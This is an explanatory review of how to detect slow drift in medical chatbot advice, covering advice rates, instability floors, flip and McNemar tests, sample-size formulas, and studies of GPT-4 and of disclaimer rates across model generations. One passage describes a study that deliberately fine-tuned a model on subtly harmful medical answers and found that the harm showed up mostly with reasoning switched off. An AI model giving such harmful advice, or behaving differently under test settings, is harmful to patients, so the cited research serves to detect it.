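# Detecting gradual drift in medical AI advice across patient populations

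## What gradual drift in medical AI advice is and where it comes from

Gradual drift in medical AI advice is a slow change in what an AI system recommends to comparable patients, or in how well its recommendations fit current medical standards. For example, a chatbot given a set of written chest-pain stories might advise emergency care 90% of the time in January and 87% of the time when given the same stories in June. Any single June conversation would look normal, because most replies still advise emergency care and a patient who gets different advice can't know that it used to be slightly rarer.

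### Advice as a rate

Most health chatbots run on large language models, programs that write text one word or word piece at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects later ones, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge after a few words and end in different recommendations. *Applications and Concerns of ChatGPT and Other Conversational Large Language Models*, a systematic review of the health literature, cites this randomness as the reason the same prompt may give different users different answers.

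The quantity to measure is therefore the advice rate, which is the probability that a system gives a particular recommendation, such as "go to the emergency department", for a given kind of case. Estimating it requires replicates, which are repeats of exactly the same prompt to the same system.

Early models' answers to the same case varied widely. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, gave a September 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 the same simulated patients in five separate sessions. For patients described by 44 details of history and examination, at least three of the five sessions agreed on a diagnosis category only 56% of the time. The chatbot had created a new scoring formula in each session. On a simpler dataset, built from a standard seven-item checklist that counts recent aspirin use as adding to the risk,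 four of the five formulas did the same, but one counted aspirin as lowering the risk.

Newer systems vary less between runs, though many still vary. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) studied telephone triage, which means deciding how urgently a caller needs care and where. They ran 50 intake notes through OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times each, asking for one of five levels of urgency. With the plain model, 20% of the notes received more than one level across the ten runs. Web search raised that to 26%, while making the model work through a nurses' guideline question by question lowered it to 6%. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), four of 13 systems chose identical answers to every question on all three runs, and the least repeatable system did so on 92.3% of questions.

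A rate still makes sense for a perfectly repeatable system, because it can be calculated across cases as well as across replicates, which are repeated runs of the same case. A 90% rate of emergency advice for chest pain could mean that every patient story gets that advice nine times in ten, or that nine stories in ten always get it and the tenth never does. The patient with the tenth story is much worse off in the second situation, and distinguishing the two requires replicates.

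How a tester summarizes repeated answers also matters. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) put 230 questions about over-the-counter medicines to eight models, five times each, and took the most common of the five answers as final. That suits a test of accuracy, but it would discard most of the evidence of drift, because a question on which "no" falls from five replies in five to three in five keeps the same final answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, records how often each treatment option appears in 738 responses per combination of case and treatment type. Its results also depended on the form of the question, so an advice rate describes a model only under a particular way of asking. For example, the models recommended some options that they rated as worse than nothing under one form of question but not under another.

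Physicians' judgments vary too. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings of the same scenarios varied more than the models' did, with median standard deviations of 0.77 to 1.39 against 0.40 to 0.55. But physicians don't all change their habits at once, whereas a change to a popular model reaches everyone who uses it.

### How many people the advice reaches

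OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million. If one in a thousand of the 300 million described chest pain, a shift of three percentage points in ChatGPT's advice would mean different advice for about 9,000 people a week.

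Surveys suggest that many users act on what they read, or at least mean to. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and that 15% of all adults use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

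### Four processes that share the name

Researchers apply the word "drift" to several different processes. The most direct is an abrupt change by the company, which can retrain or replace the model, edit the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or alter the databases that the model searches. OpenAI replaced the model for free users twice in one spring, with GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI announced both changes, but hospitals may not always know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, according to *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025). An update can also change advice unintentionally. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes how tuning for one goal, such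 as speed, can lower performance on another, and how training on new material can make a model lose what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups of patients.

Case mix, the make-up of the questions and patients that reach a system in a given period, can change even when the model does not, and it usually shifts slowly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse. In the United States, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over. If use among older people catches up, more chest-pain questions will come from people at real risk of a heart attack, and the share of replies advising emergency care ought to rise.

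Case mix includes the way people write. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on triage cases that differed in the patient's gender or tone but not in the clinical facts, and the models' recommendations changed more than the physicians' did. Product features can also change the input. Since July, ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect their medical records, so the same complaint can now come with years of laboratory results. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier example from medical imaging in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a paper from an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. After a software update to a mammography scanner, an unchanged AI system recalled women for further checks at three times the previous rate, even though the women themselves had not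 changed.

A change in case mix alone isn't drift as defined above, because comparable patients still get the same advice. But it does change the totals that emergency departments have to handle. A tester can separate the two effects with a fixed question panel, which is a set of cases put to a system repeatedly on a schedule. The chest-pain stories from January and June are a small example.

Medical knowledge can also change while the model stays the same. The advice rate may then stay at 90% all year even though the standard that made 90% right has been replaced. Guan and colleagues call this knowledge staleness. A revised threshold for diagnosing diabetes creates a mismatch overnight. But guidelines change on separate schedules, and the system that Janiszewski and colleagues built draws on 314 of them for adult telephone triage alone. Together, these changes would cause a slow decline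 in an unchanged model's accuracy, and a fixed question panel would miss it completely if the testers kept using the answer key from January.

Finally, users and medical records can come to reflect earlier AI advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which patients brought to their visits the advice of a chatbot that leaned against medication and towards diagnostic tests. Their doctors prescribed less often and ordered at least one test in 24.7% of visits, against 21–22% for patients without the chatbot. The chatbot's influence was not obviously bad, since its users were also 1.1 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. Still, a later model that learns from or consults the records of such visits is using evidence of a style of practice that an earlier chatbot helped to create. The experiment covers only the first half of this loop. The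 whole loop would almost necessarily be slow, because the advice has to pass through visits, records and a new model.

In real cases, these processes occur together. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of a sepsis alarm that prompts early treatment. The treatment changes the patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order, and the link between early signs and later diagnosis. The researchers consider it an open problem to determine how much each such cause contributes to a fall in performance.

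### What an average can hide

A series of sudden changes can look gradual when averaged across users. If six chatbots with equal numbers of users have their scores drop overnight from 90% to 87%, one chatbot per month, the average across all users falls by half a point a month and reaches 87% after six months, even though no chatbot changed gradually. Similar staggering exists within a single company. In July, OpenAI was serving GPT-5.5 Instant to free users and GPT-5.6 Sol to paying ones, and in November it announced improved clinical answers for health workers in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. If one update raises scores and another lowers them, the average may not change at all, even though both groups of users get different advice from before.

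The timescale is also shorter than the one regulators have had in mind. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, a gradual drift might unfold over five to ten years and an abrupt one within days or weeks. But a chatbot can get a new model in March and another in May, so for chatbots "gradual" has to mean over weeks or months.

Averages hide differences between patients in the same way. The overall advice rate $A$ is a weighted sum,

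$$A = \sum_k w_k\, p_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of cases of kind $k$ and $p_k$ is the advice rate for that kind. Either factor can move. Suppose that some chest-pain stories describe classic crushing pain and others vaguer symptoms such as nausea and fatigue. With invented figures, the same fall from 90% to 87% can have three quite different histories:

| | Share of classic stories | Advice rate, classic | Share of vague stories | Advice rate, vague | Overall rate |
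|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 95% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| June, all advice shifts | 80% | 92% | 20% | 67% | 87% |
| June, only advice on vague stories shifts | 80% | 95% | 20% | 55% | 87% |
| June, only the case mix shifts | 68% | 95% | 32% | 70% | 87% |

A fixed question panel rules out the last row, because the share of each kind of story cannot change. Only a breakdown by kind of story can separate the other two June rows. If the drift is confined to one group, that group loses fifteen points instead of three. The groups could also be age groups, languages or medical topics. For example, an update might change advice on antidepressants but not on chest pain. Rotalinti and colleagues add that a drift with little clinical importance can still raise legal problems if it disadvantages a protected group.

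### Why researchers expected older models to decay

Much of the thinking about drift developed around an older kind of medical AI, a model trained for one task on the records of a known set of patients. Such a model learns the practices of a particular place and period along with the medicine, so its predictions fit less well as patients and practices change. Guan and colleagues collect evidence of this. Seven models of acute kidney injury, followed over nine years, still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes less closely. Models of hospital deaths, tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, maintained their performance for more than a year and then slowly got worse.

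Kellogg and colleagues argue that this expectation does not carry over directly to general language models. Nobody trained ChatGPT to predict sepsis at one hospital, so it has no close initial fit to lose as the patient population changes. Most clinical tasks probably lie outside its training data from the start. They still expect a language model to behave differently in different populations, in ways that are hard to predict, and they propose monitoring abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, instead of each task separately. Their argument is based on how the models are built, without measurements over time to support it. It also addresses only one cause of decline. A general model can still become outdated as guidelines change, and its maker can still replace it with one that does worse on a given topic.

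### Telling harm from improvement

Drift can make advice better or worse, so a fall from 90% to 87% in how often a system recommends emergency care could be an improvement. The plain GPT-5.2 model that Janiszewski and colleagues tested chose too urgent a level of care in 44% of 566 written scenarios and too low a level in 10%. A system like that could well give better advice if it recommended emergency care less often. Other systems err heavily in both directions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. If ChatGPT Health's rate of emergency recommendations fell by three points, people might be spared needless trips to crowded emergency departments, or more heart attacks might be missed.

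Companies intend their updates as improvements. OpenAI reports that the share of health responses with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but the figure compares live traffic at different dates, so a change in what people asked could account for part of the drop. A count of factual errors also doesn't show whether the chatbot now sends more or fewer people to hospital. Rotalinti and colleagues advise scrutiny even of unexpected improvements, and they separate a loss of sensitivity, which means missed illness, from a loss of specificity, which means false alarms. Separating the two for the chest-pain stories would require clinicians to mark the true emergencies in advance, so that a tester could track the advice rate for those apart from the rate for the rest.

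## Why single-prompt tests miss small shifts

A single-prompt test gives a model each question once and scores the answer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies of medical advice work this way. This can be enough to compare two models of very different quality, but it is a poor way to detect a slight change in one model.

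Suppose a tester writes 100 chest-pain stories and gives each to a chatbot once in January and once in June. For every story, the chatbot has a 90% chance of advising emergency care in January and an 87% chance in June. On average, the tester will count 90 emergency answers in January and 87 in June, but chance alone typically moves each count up or down by about three. In roughly 29% of such comparisons, the June count will equal or exceed the January count.

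Marking answers only as right or wrong can hide changes in them. MedAgentBench, a test of AI agents that order tests and medicines in a simulated hospital record system, scores one attempt per task. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran 50 of its tasks five times each with identical inputs. One model, a small version of Llama, placed orders in 43 of the tasks when it answered with some randomness, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 22 of those tasks all five runs failed, so the changes in orders did not affect the score.

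### How little a shift adds to the flip rate

The tester could instead compare the answers story by story and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of stories in which the recommendation differs between the two dates. Some answers will flip even if the model hasn't changed, and the flip rate in that case is called the instability floor. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) derives the relationship between the flip rate and this floor. The paper compares descriptions of the patient, such as race or insurance, but its algebra doesn't depend on what separates the two conditions, so it also applies to two dates.

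Take one story, with probability $p_1$ of emergency advice in January and $p_2$ in June, and one independent answer on each date. The answers differ if only the January one advises emergency care or if only the June one does:

$$d = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) = p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2.$$

If the tester asked twice in January, both probabilities would be $p_1$, and the same formula would give January's floor, $f_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$. June's floor is $f_2 = 2p_2(1-p_2)$. The mean of the two floors is $p_1 + p_2 - p_1^2 - p_2^2$. Subtracting that from $d$ leaves $p_1^2 - 2p_1p_2 + p_2^2$, which is the square of the shift, so

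$$d = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{2} + (p_2 - p_1)^2.$$

For a whole panel of stories, each term becomes an average over the stories.

With advice rates of 0.90 and 0.87, the floors are 18% and 22.62%, and their mean is 20.31%. The shift of 0.03 contributes its square, 0.0009, so the expected flip rate is 20.40%. The drift accounts for nine flips in every ten thousand pairs of answers. Yet if one million people brought such a story to the chatbot, 30,000 fewer would get emergency advice at the June rate than at the January rate. If each of those million consultations took place once on each date, the answers would on average fall out like this:

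| | June: emergency care | June: other advice |
|---|---|---|
| January: emergency care | 783,000 | 117,000 |
| January: other advice | 87,000 | 13,000 |

The flips come to 204,000, of which randomness alone explains 203,100.

Small shifts are hard to find this way because the flip rate rises with the square of the shift. A shift of 30 percentage points adds nine points to the flip rate, a shift of ten adds one, and a shift of three adds only 0.09. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence that nothing has changed.

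The tester also needs the floors from both dates, because January's alone can be misleading. A flip rate of 20.4% is 2.4 points above January's floor of 18%, but most of that gap arises because answers at 87% are noisier than answers at 90%. If the advice rate had risen to 93% instead, the shift would be just as large, but the flip rate would be 15.6%, which is below January's floor. The tester has to collect replicates in January, because it's impossible to measure January's floor in June if the company has since replaced the hosted model.

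In July 2026, Xiao and colleagues asked three chatbots the same 150 respiratory questions twice, about ten days apart. The answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of the questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. But they asked each question only once per round and could not see whether the companies had changed anything in between, so they did not attribute the differences to randomness alone.

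A flip count detects a shift more clearly when the shift falls entirely on a few cases. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same story, both floors are zero. If three stories in a hundred then switch completely from emergency care to other advice, the flip rate is 3%, all of it from drift. The advice rate falls by three points, as in the earlier example. The usefulness of a flip count therefore depends heavily on how noisy the answers are.

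### How large the floors are

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often repeated runs on the same case disagree for an AI agent that triages a patient, orders tests, reassesses, prescribes and writes up the case. They ran each of 16 synthetic vignettes, some clear-cut and some borderline, ten times with nothing changed. They then compared pairs of runs on six yes-or-no actions, such as admission or any opioid prescription. On the main model, the action differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, which gives a pooled floor of 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

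The floor varied by action, from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 2.5% for opioids to 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for judging caution, so the model may have interpreted that question in different ways. Of the 96 combinations of vignette and action, 75 came out the same in all ten runs, so the entire floor came from the other 21.

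Sixteen vignettes are not many, and an earlier pass with four had given a pooled floor of 13.6%. The differences between models were much larger than that, though, with pooled floors from 2.5% to 23.7%:

| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 | Floor after a majority vote of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | not tested | not tested |
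| Claude Haiku 4.5 (main model) | 8.7% | not tested | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

Sonnet had six runs instead of ten, and for the two Claude models, the researchers could identify which model answered only from what the calling software reported. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so size doesn't predict the floor here. A tester has to measure the floor for each action on the system being tested.

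These floors are averages over pairs of runs, but some studies report a different quantity under a similar name. For example, the 20% that Janiszewski and colleagues reported for their triage notes counts any disagreement across ten runs. Adding runs can only increase that share. A story with an advice rate of 90% has a floor of 18%, but ten runs of it have a 65% chance of including at least one disagreement. *Same Patient, Different Order* reports both measures. For one model, half of the tasks with orders showed some difference across five runs, while the average disagreement between pairs of runs was 29%. The flip-rate equation requires the pairwise measure.

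### Why removing the randomness can hide the drift

The table suggests that setting the temperature to 0 can stop a model's answers from varying between runs, though this is less reliable for hosted models. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the choice of each word piece, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one. At that setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave identical answers every time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, reached through the company Groq, still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Rounding in the server's arithmetic can depend on which other requests it is processing, and when two word pieces are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen.

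Even a perfectly repeatable test can miss the drift. Suppose the chatbot gives its recommendation as a single word, and the probability of "emergency" falls from 90% to 87% between two test dates. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word, so it would recommend emergency care every time on both dates. The tester would find no change, while patients, whose version of the chatbot samples at random, would be getting the 87% rate. For a borderline story, the test would instead exaggerate the drift by turning a move from 51% to 49% into a complete reversal. For related reasons, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature to 0 raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

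Majority voting has a milder form of the same defect. Taking the most common of five answers removed 39% of the main model's floor (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%), but it would also shrink the chest-pain drift from three points to less than one. If single answers recommend emergency care 90% of the time, the majority of five does so 99.1% of the time. If the single-answer rate falls to 87%, the majority rate falls only to 98.2%.

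Other settings can matter even more than temperature. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately trained a small model on medical answers, three-quarters of which were subtly harmful. The model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions when it reasoned step by step before answering, and on 42% when reasoning was switched off. A tester who left reasoning on would have learned very little about a product that runs with it off to save money. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing at the deployed system's settings and accepting the resulting noise.

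### Counting the direction of the flips

In the table of a million consultations, 117,000 lost an emergency recommendation and 87,000 gained one. The drift is the difference, a net loss of 30,000. A flip count adds the two figures together, so it doesn't show this loss.

McNemar's test (1947) keeps track of the direction of each change. The tester ignores every story that got the same advice on both dates and sorts the rest into losses, $b$, and gains, $c$. If no advice rate has changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. With 1,000 chest-pain stories, the expected split is 117 losses to 87 gains, and $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The tester doesn't need to estimate how often advice flips when no rate has changed. One answer per story on each date can therefore be enough to find drift, provided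 that there are enough different stories and the tester records the direction of each flip.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with several altered versions of it on 25,282 benchmark questions. Rerunning the model, or moving it to other hardware or software, changed whether the answer was right on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions. For two versions that stored some of the model's numbers in fewer bits, the rates were almost equal, at 8.71% and 9.03%. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second was 0.79 percentage points less accurate, with about 1,240 answers going from right to wrong and about 1,040 from wrong to right. If both directions were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 50,000 tries. The paper's test detects only deterioration, but a monitor of medical advice needs the two-sided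 form because a rise in emergency recommendations matters as well as a fall.

Tests for a net change in one direction can miss opposite shifts that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases with one answer per condition. When every case shifted up by ten points, McNemar's test detected the change in 94% of simulations. When half the cases shifted up and half down, it detected the change in 5% (no better than its false-alarm rate), even though the flip rates were nearly the same (12.2% and 11.7%). An update that sent more young adults and fewer older ones to the emergency department could easily pass such a test. Detecting that change requires testing the groups separately.

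### How many answers a three-point shift requires

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent answers needed on each date:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the term in square brackets is again the mean of the two instability floors, 0.2031, and the formula gives about 1,770 answers per date. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this kind of approximation in its power calculations.

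Medical test sets are usually smaller than that. Xiao and colleagues used 150 questions, and Janiszewski and colleagues used 566 scenarios, 50 of which they ran repeatedly. Neither group set out to measure drift, but the formula shows what sets of those sizes could do with one answer per case:

| Independent answers per date | Smallest fall from 90% with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a fall to 87% |
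|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 22 points | 8% |
| 150 | about 12 points | 13% |
| 566 | about 5.5 points | 35% |
| 1,770 | 3 points | 80% |

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many cases. Kaplan found a similar range in practice. With 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points where the model gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and up to 11 points where its answers were more mixed. Kaplan also found that the language model used to grade the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better grader.

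The figure of 1,770 assumes that every story has the same advice rate. The number needed can be much lower if most stories always get the same answer. In the earlier example, where 3% of such stories switch completely, about 250 stories would be enough.

### Why replicates are not extra patients

It would be convenient to write 177 stories and ask each one ten times. That gives 1,770 answers, but they are worth 1,770 independent ones only if every story shifts by the same amount. Miller's more general formula makes the difference clear by replacing the square bracket with

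$$\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{K_1} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{K_2}.$$

Here $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ measure the randomness of a single answer on each date, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of replicates, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the shift varies from story to story. Adding replicates reduces the effect of this randomness but does not change $\omega^2$. If all the stories have one common rate on each date, $\omega^2$ is zero, and with single answers the formula reduces to the one for two proportions.

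Now suppose that the three-point average fall comes from one story in ten, in which the advice rate drops from 90% to 60%, while the rates for the others don't change. With ten replicates, the tester needs about 240 stories instead of 177. With 100 replicates, the number falls to about 88, and more replicates can't bring it below about 71. A panel of 20 stories has a 12% chance of including none of the affected ones, in which case even a thousand replicates of each story would miss the drop.

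Replicates are still worth including because they are easy to run and are the only way to measure the floor or a shift in one particular story. They also support firm conclusions about the panel itself, but they are not evidence about patients whose stories are not in the panel. Related questions cause a similar problem, for example when a tester makes ten stories from one template by changing the age. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

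### Small groups and many comparisons

If the advice rate falls by three points in a group that makes up 5% of the traffic, the overall rate falls by only $0.05 \times 3 = 0.15$ points. Detecting that fall, from 90% to 89.85%, would take about 632,000 answers per date. Testing the group alone takes the usual 1,770 answers, but a tester who has to find its members in ordinary traffic would need about 35,400 randomly chosen conversations. Kaplan saw the same dilution in a pilot run with seven kinds of undesirable behaviour. The model's self-interest score fell by about 18 points after the harmful training, while the overall score did not move.

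So a tester should check each patient group and medical topic separately, but each added comparison is another chance for a false alarm. Six patient groups and ten topics make 60 cells. At the 5% level, an unchanged model would trigger three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 95% if the cells were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 60, so a cell counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.00083. This raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.34, so each cell needs about 3,950 independent answers per date, or 237,000 for the whole grid. Repeating the comparison every week would increase the number of false alarms again.

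The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which *evalci* also offers, is a less strict correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, controlled the false discovery rate across 1,386 comparisons and found no difference that remained significant, though one of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

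Kübler and colleagues run a pooled test across tasks and a second test that looks only at the largest drop on any single task. They use simulations to account for the largest of several drops often being big by chance. The pooled test is better at detecting a slight decline across all tasks, while the largest-drop test is better when the decline is concentrated in one. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the largest-drop test gave 0.014. Using both tests somewhat raises the risk of a false alarm, but a monitor that used only the pooled test would have passed that version as unchanged.

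## Studies that repeat the same medical questions over months or years

Several research groups have asked chatbots the same medical questions months apart and compared the answers. Most used between 12 and about 200 questions and asked each one once per date, so they could detect only large shifts. Even so, their results are the most direct evidence on whether medical answers change over time.

In some of these studies, researchers put the same questions to one product on different dates and record the answers as a patient would see them. In others, they compare models from different years, sometimes questioning them all within the same few weeks. Comparing models can show that newer ones answer differently, but not when the advice reaching patients changed, because that depends on which model each product was running at the time. Following one product does capture the advice patients received,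 though the researchers often can't tell which model produced it.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison falls somewhere between these designs. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions through its API, which lets software send questions to a model, so the researchers could still question the March version after the June one came out. Their eight tasks ranged from maths problems and computer code to the US medical licensing exam. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

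On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and GPT-3.5's fell by 0.8 percentage points. A much larger share of individual answers changed, 12.2% for GPT-4 and 27.9% for GPT-3.5. Together, these figures imply that at most 8.2% of GPT-4's answers went from right to wrong and at most 4.0% went from wrong to right. Any other changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same version changed its exam answers when asked again, so some of the changes between versions may be random. They did measure this on an opinion survey, where GPT-3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% of questions in the March version and 7.0% in the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of its answers changed, far more than randomness could explain. If GPT-4 was about as consistent on the exam, most of the 12.2% was real change too, but that is a guess,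 because the survey figures come from a different model and a different task.

The result that made the news was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4% in the paper's first version, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly all of these prime, while the June version called nearly every number composite, prime or not. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost ability, since neither version had really been checking for divisors.

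Chen and colleagues then reran the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version scored 84.0% and the June version scored 51.1%, which is close to chance, so it is unlikely that both had been guessing. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were multiples of 2 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30.

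The coding task shows how much grading can affect the result. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. A medical test could go wrong in the same way if software extracts the chosen option from the model's replies and the model changes how it formats them.

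Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern in general, because a model gains its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training that companies don't repeat. Companies do regularly repeat a cheaper later stage, fine-tuning, which shapes the model's behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two kinds of change can affect users similarly. A chatbot that can still recognise a heart attack but has stopped mentioning it gives a patient worse advice than before. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because a different prompt may bring back a behaviour but can't bring back a lost ability. On the medical exam, the June version of GPT-4 wrote much shorter answers and, in the example that Chen and colleagues print, skipped the step-by-step reasoning they had asked for, so a different prompt might have recovered some of the 4.2 points.

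OpenAI labelled the March and June versions, but Kaplan describes a later test, from 2026, in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two rounds. Kaplan also points out that none of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected.

### Disclaimers in successive generations of models

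Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted medical disclaimers, which are statements that the model is not a medical professional and can't replace one. They assembled 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 on each of five topics, and 1,500 images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They submitted each question to 17 language models and each image to 14 models that can read images, three times per model. Each image was accompanied by a question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They then searched the replies for disclaimer phrases and reviewed them by hand.

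| Year of the models | Number of models | Answers to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Sharma and colleagues questioned every model between 27 February and 12 April 2025, so the table compares model generations and does not record what patients saw in each year. The API can also behave differently from the consumer apps, which they name as a topic for future research.

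They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell by 8.1 percentage points a year (p = 0.028). A straight line fitted to the four yearly averages gives the same figures, so the significance test uses only four data points, and the first and highest comes from a single model. Without that point, the averages still fall by about 5.7 points a year. The 2024 average also depends heavily on one model. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, which accounts for 6.4 of that year's 7.5 points if the nine models count equally.

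The decline is more convincing within each company, where a changing mix of companies can't explain it. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4, 14.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and zero with GPT-4.5. Google's Flash models fell from 57.2% to 2.1%, Anthropic's from 7.3% with Claude 3 Opus to 1.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and xAI's from 6% to zero.

Disclaimer rates differed greatly by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 27.3% on symptoms and treatment, 13.7% on emergencies, 9.6% on test results and only 0.3% on medicines, where the rate could hardly fall further. Among the 2025 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash gave any disclaimers on mental health, and its overall rate was 2.1%, so the 2025 average for mental health can't have been above 3%. Mental health therefore accounts for more than three-fifths of the fall in the overall rate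 from 26.3% to 0.97%.

Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging it with the other three 2025 models gives about 10%. So disclaimers on images roughly halved across these generations, and nearly disappeared outside Google's models. The rate also fell across versions of GPT-4o. For mammograms, it was 11.7% with the May 2024 version, 1.7% with the August version and zero with the November version.

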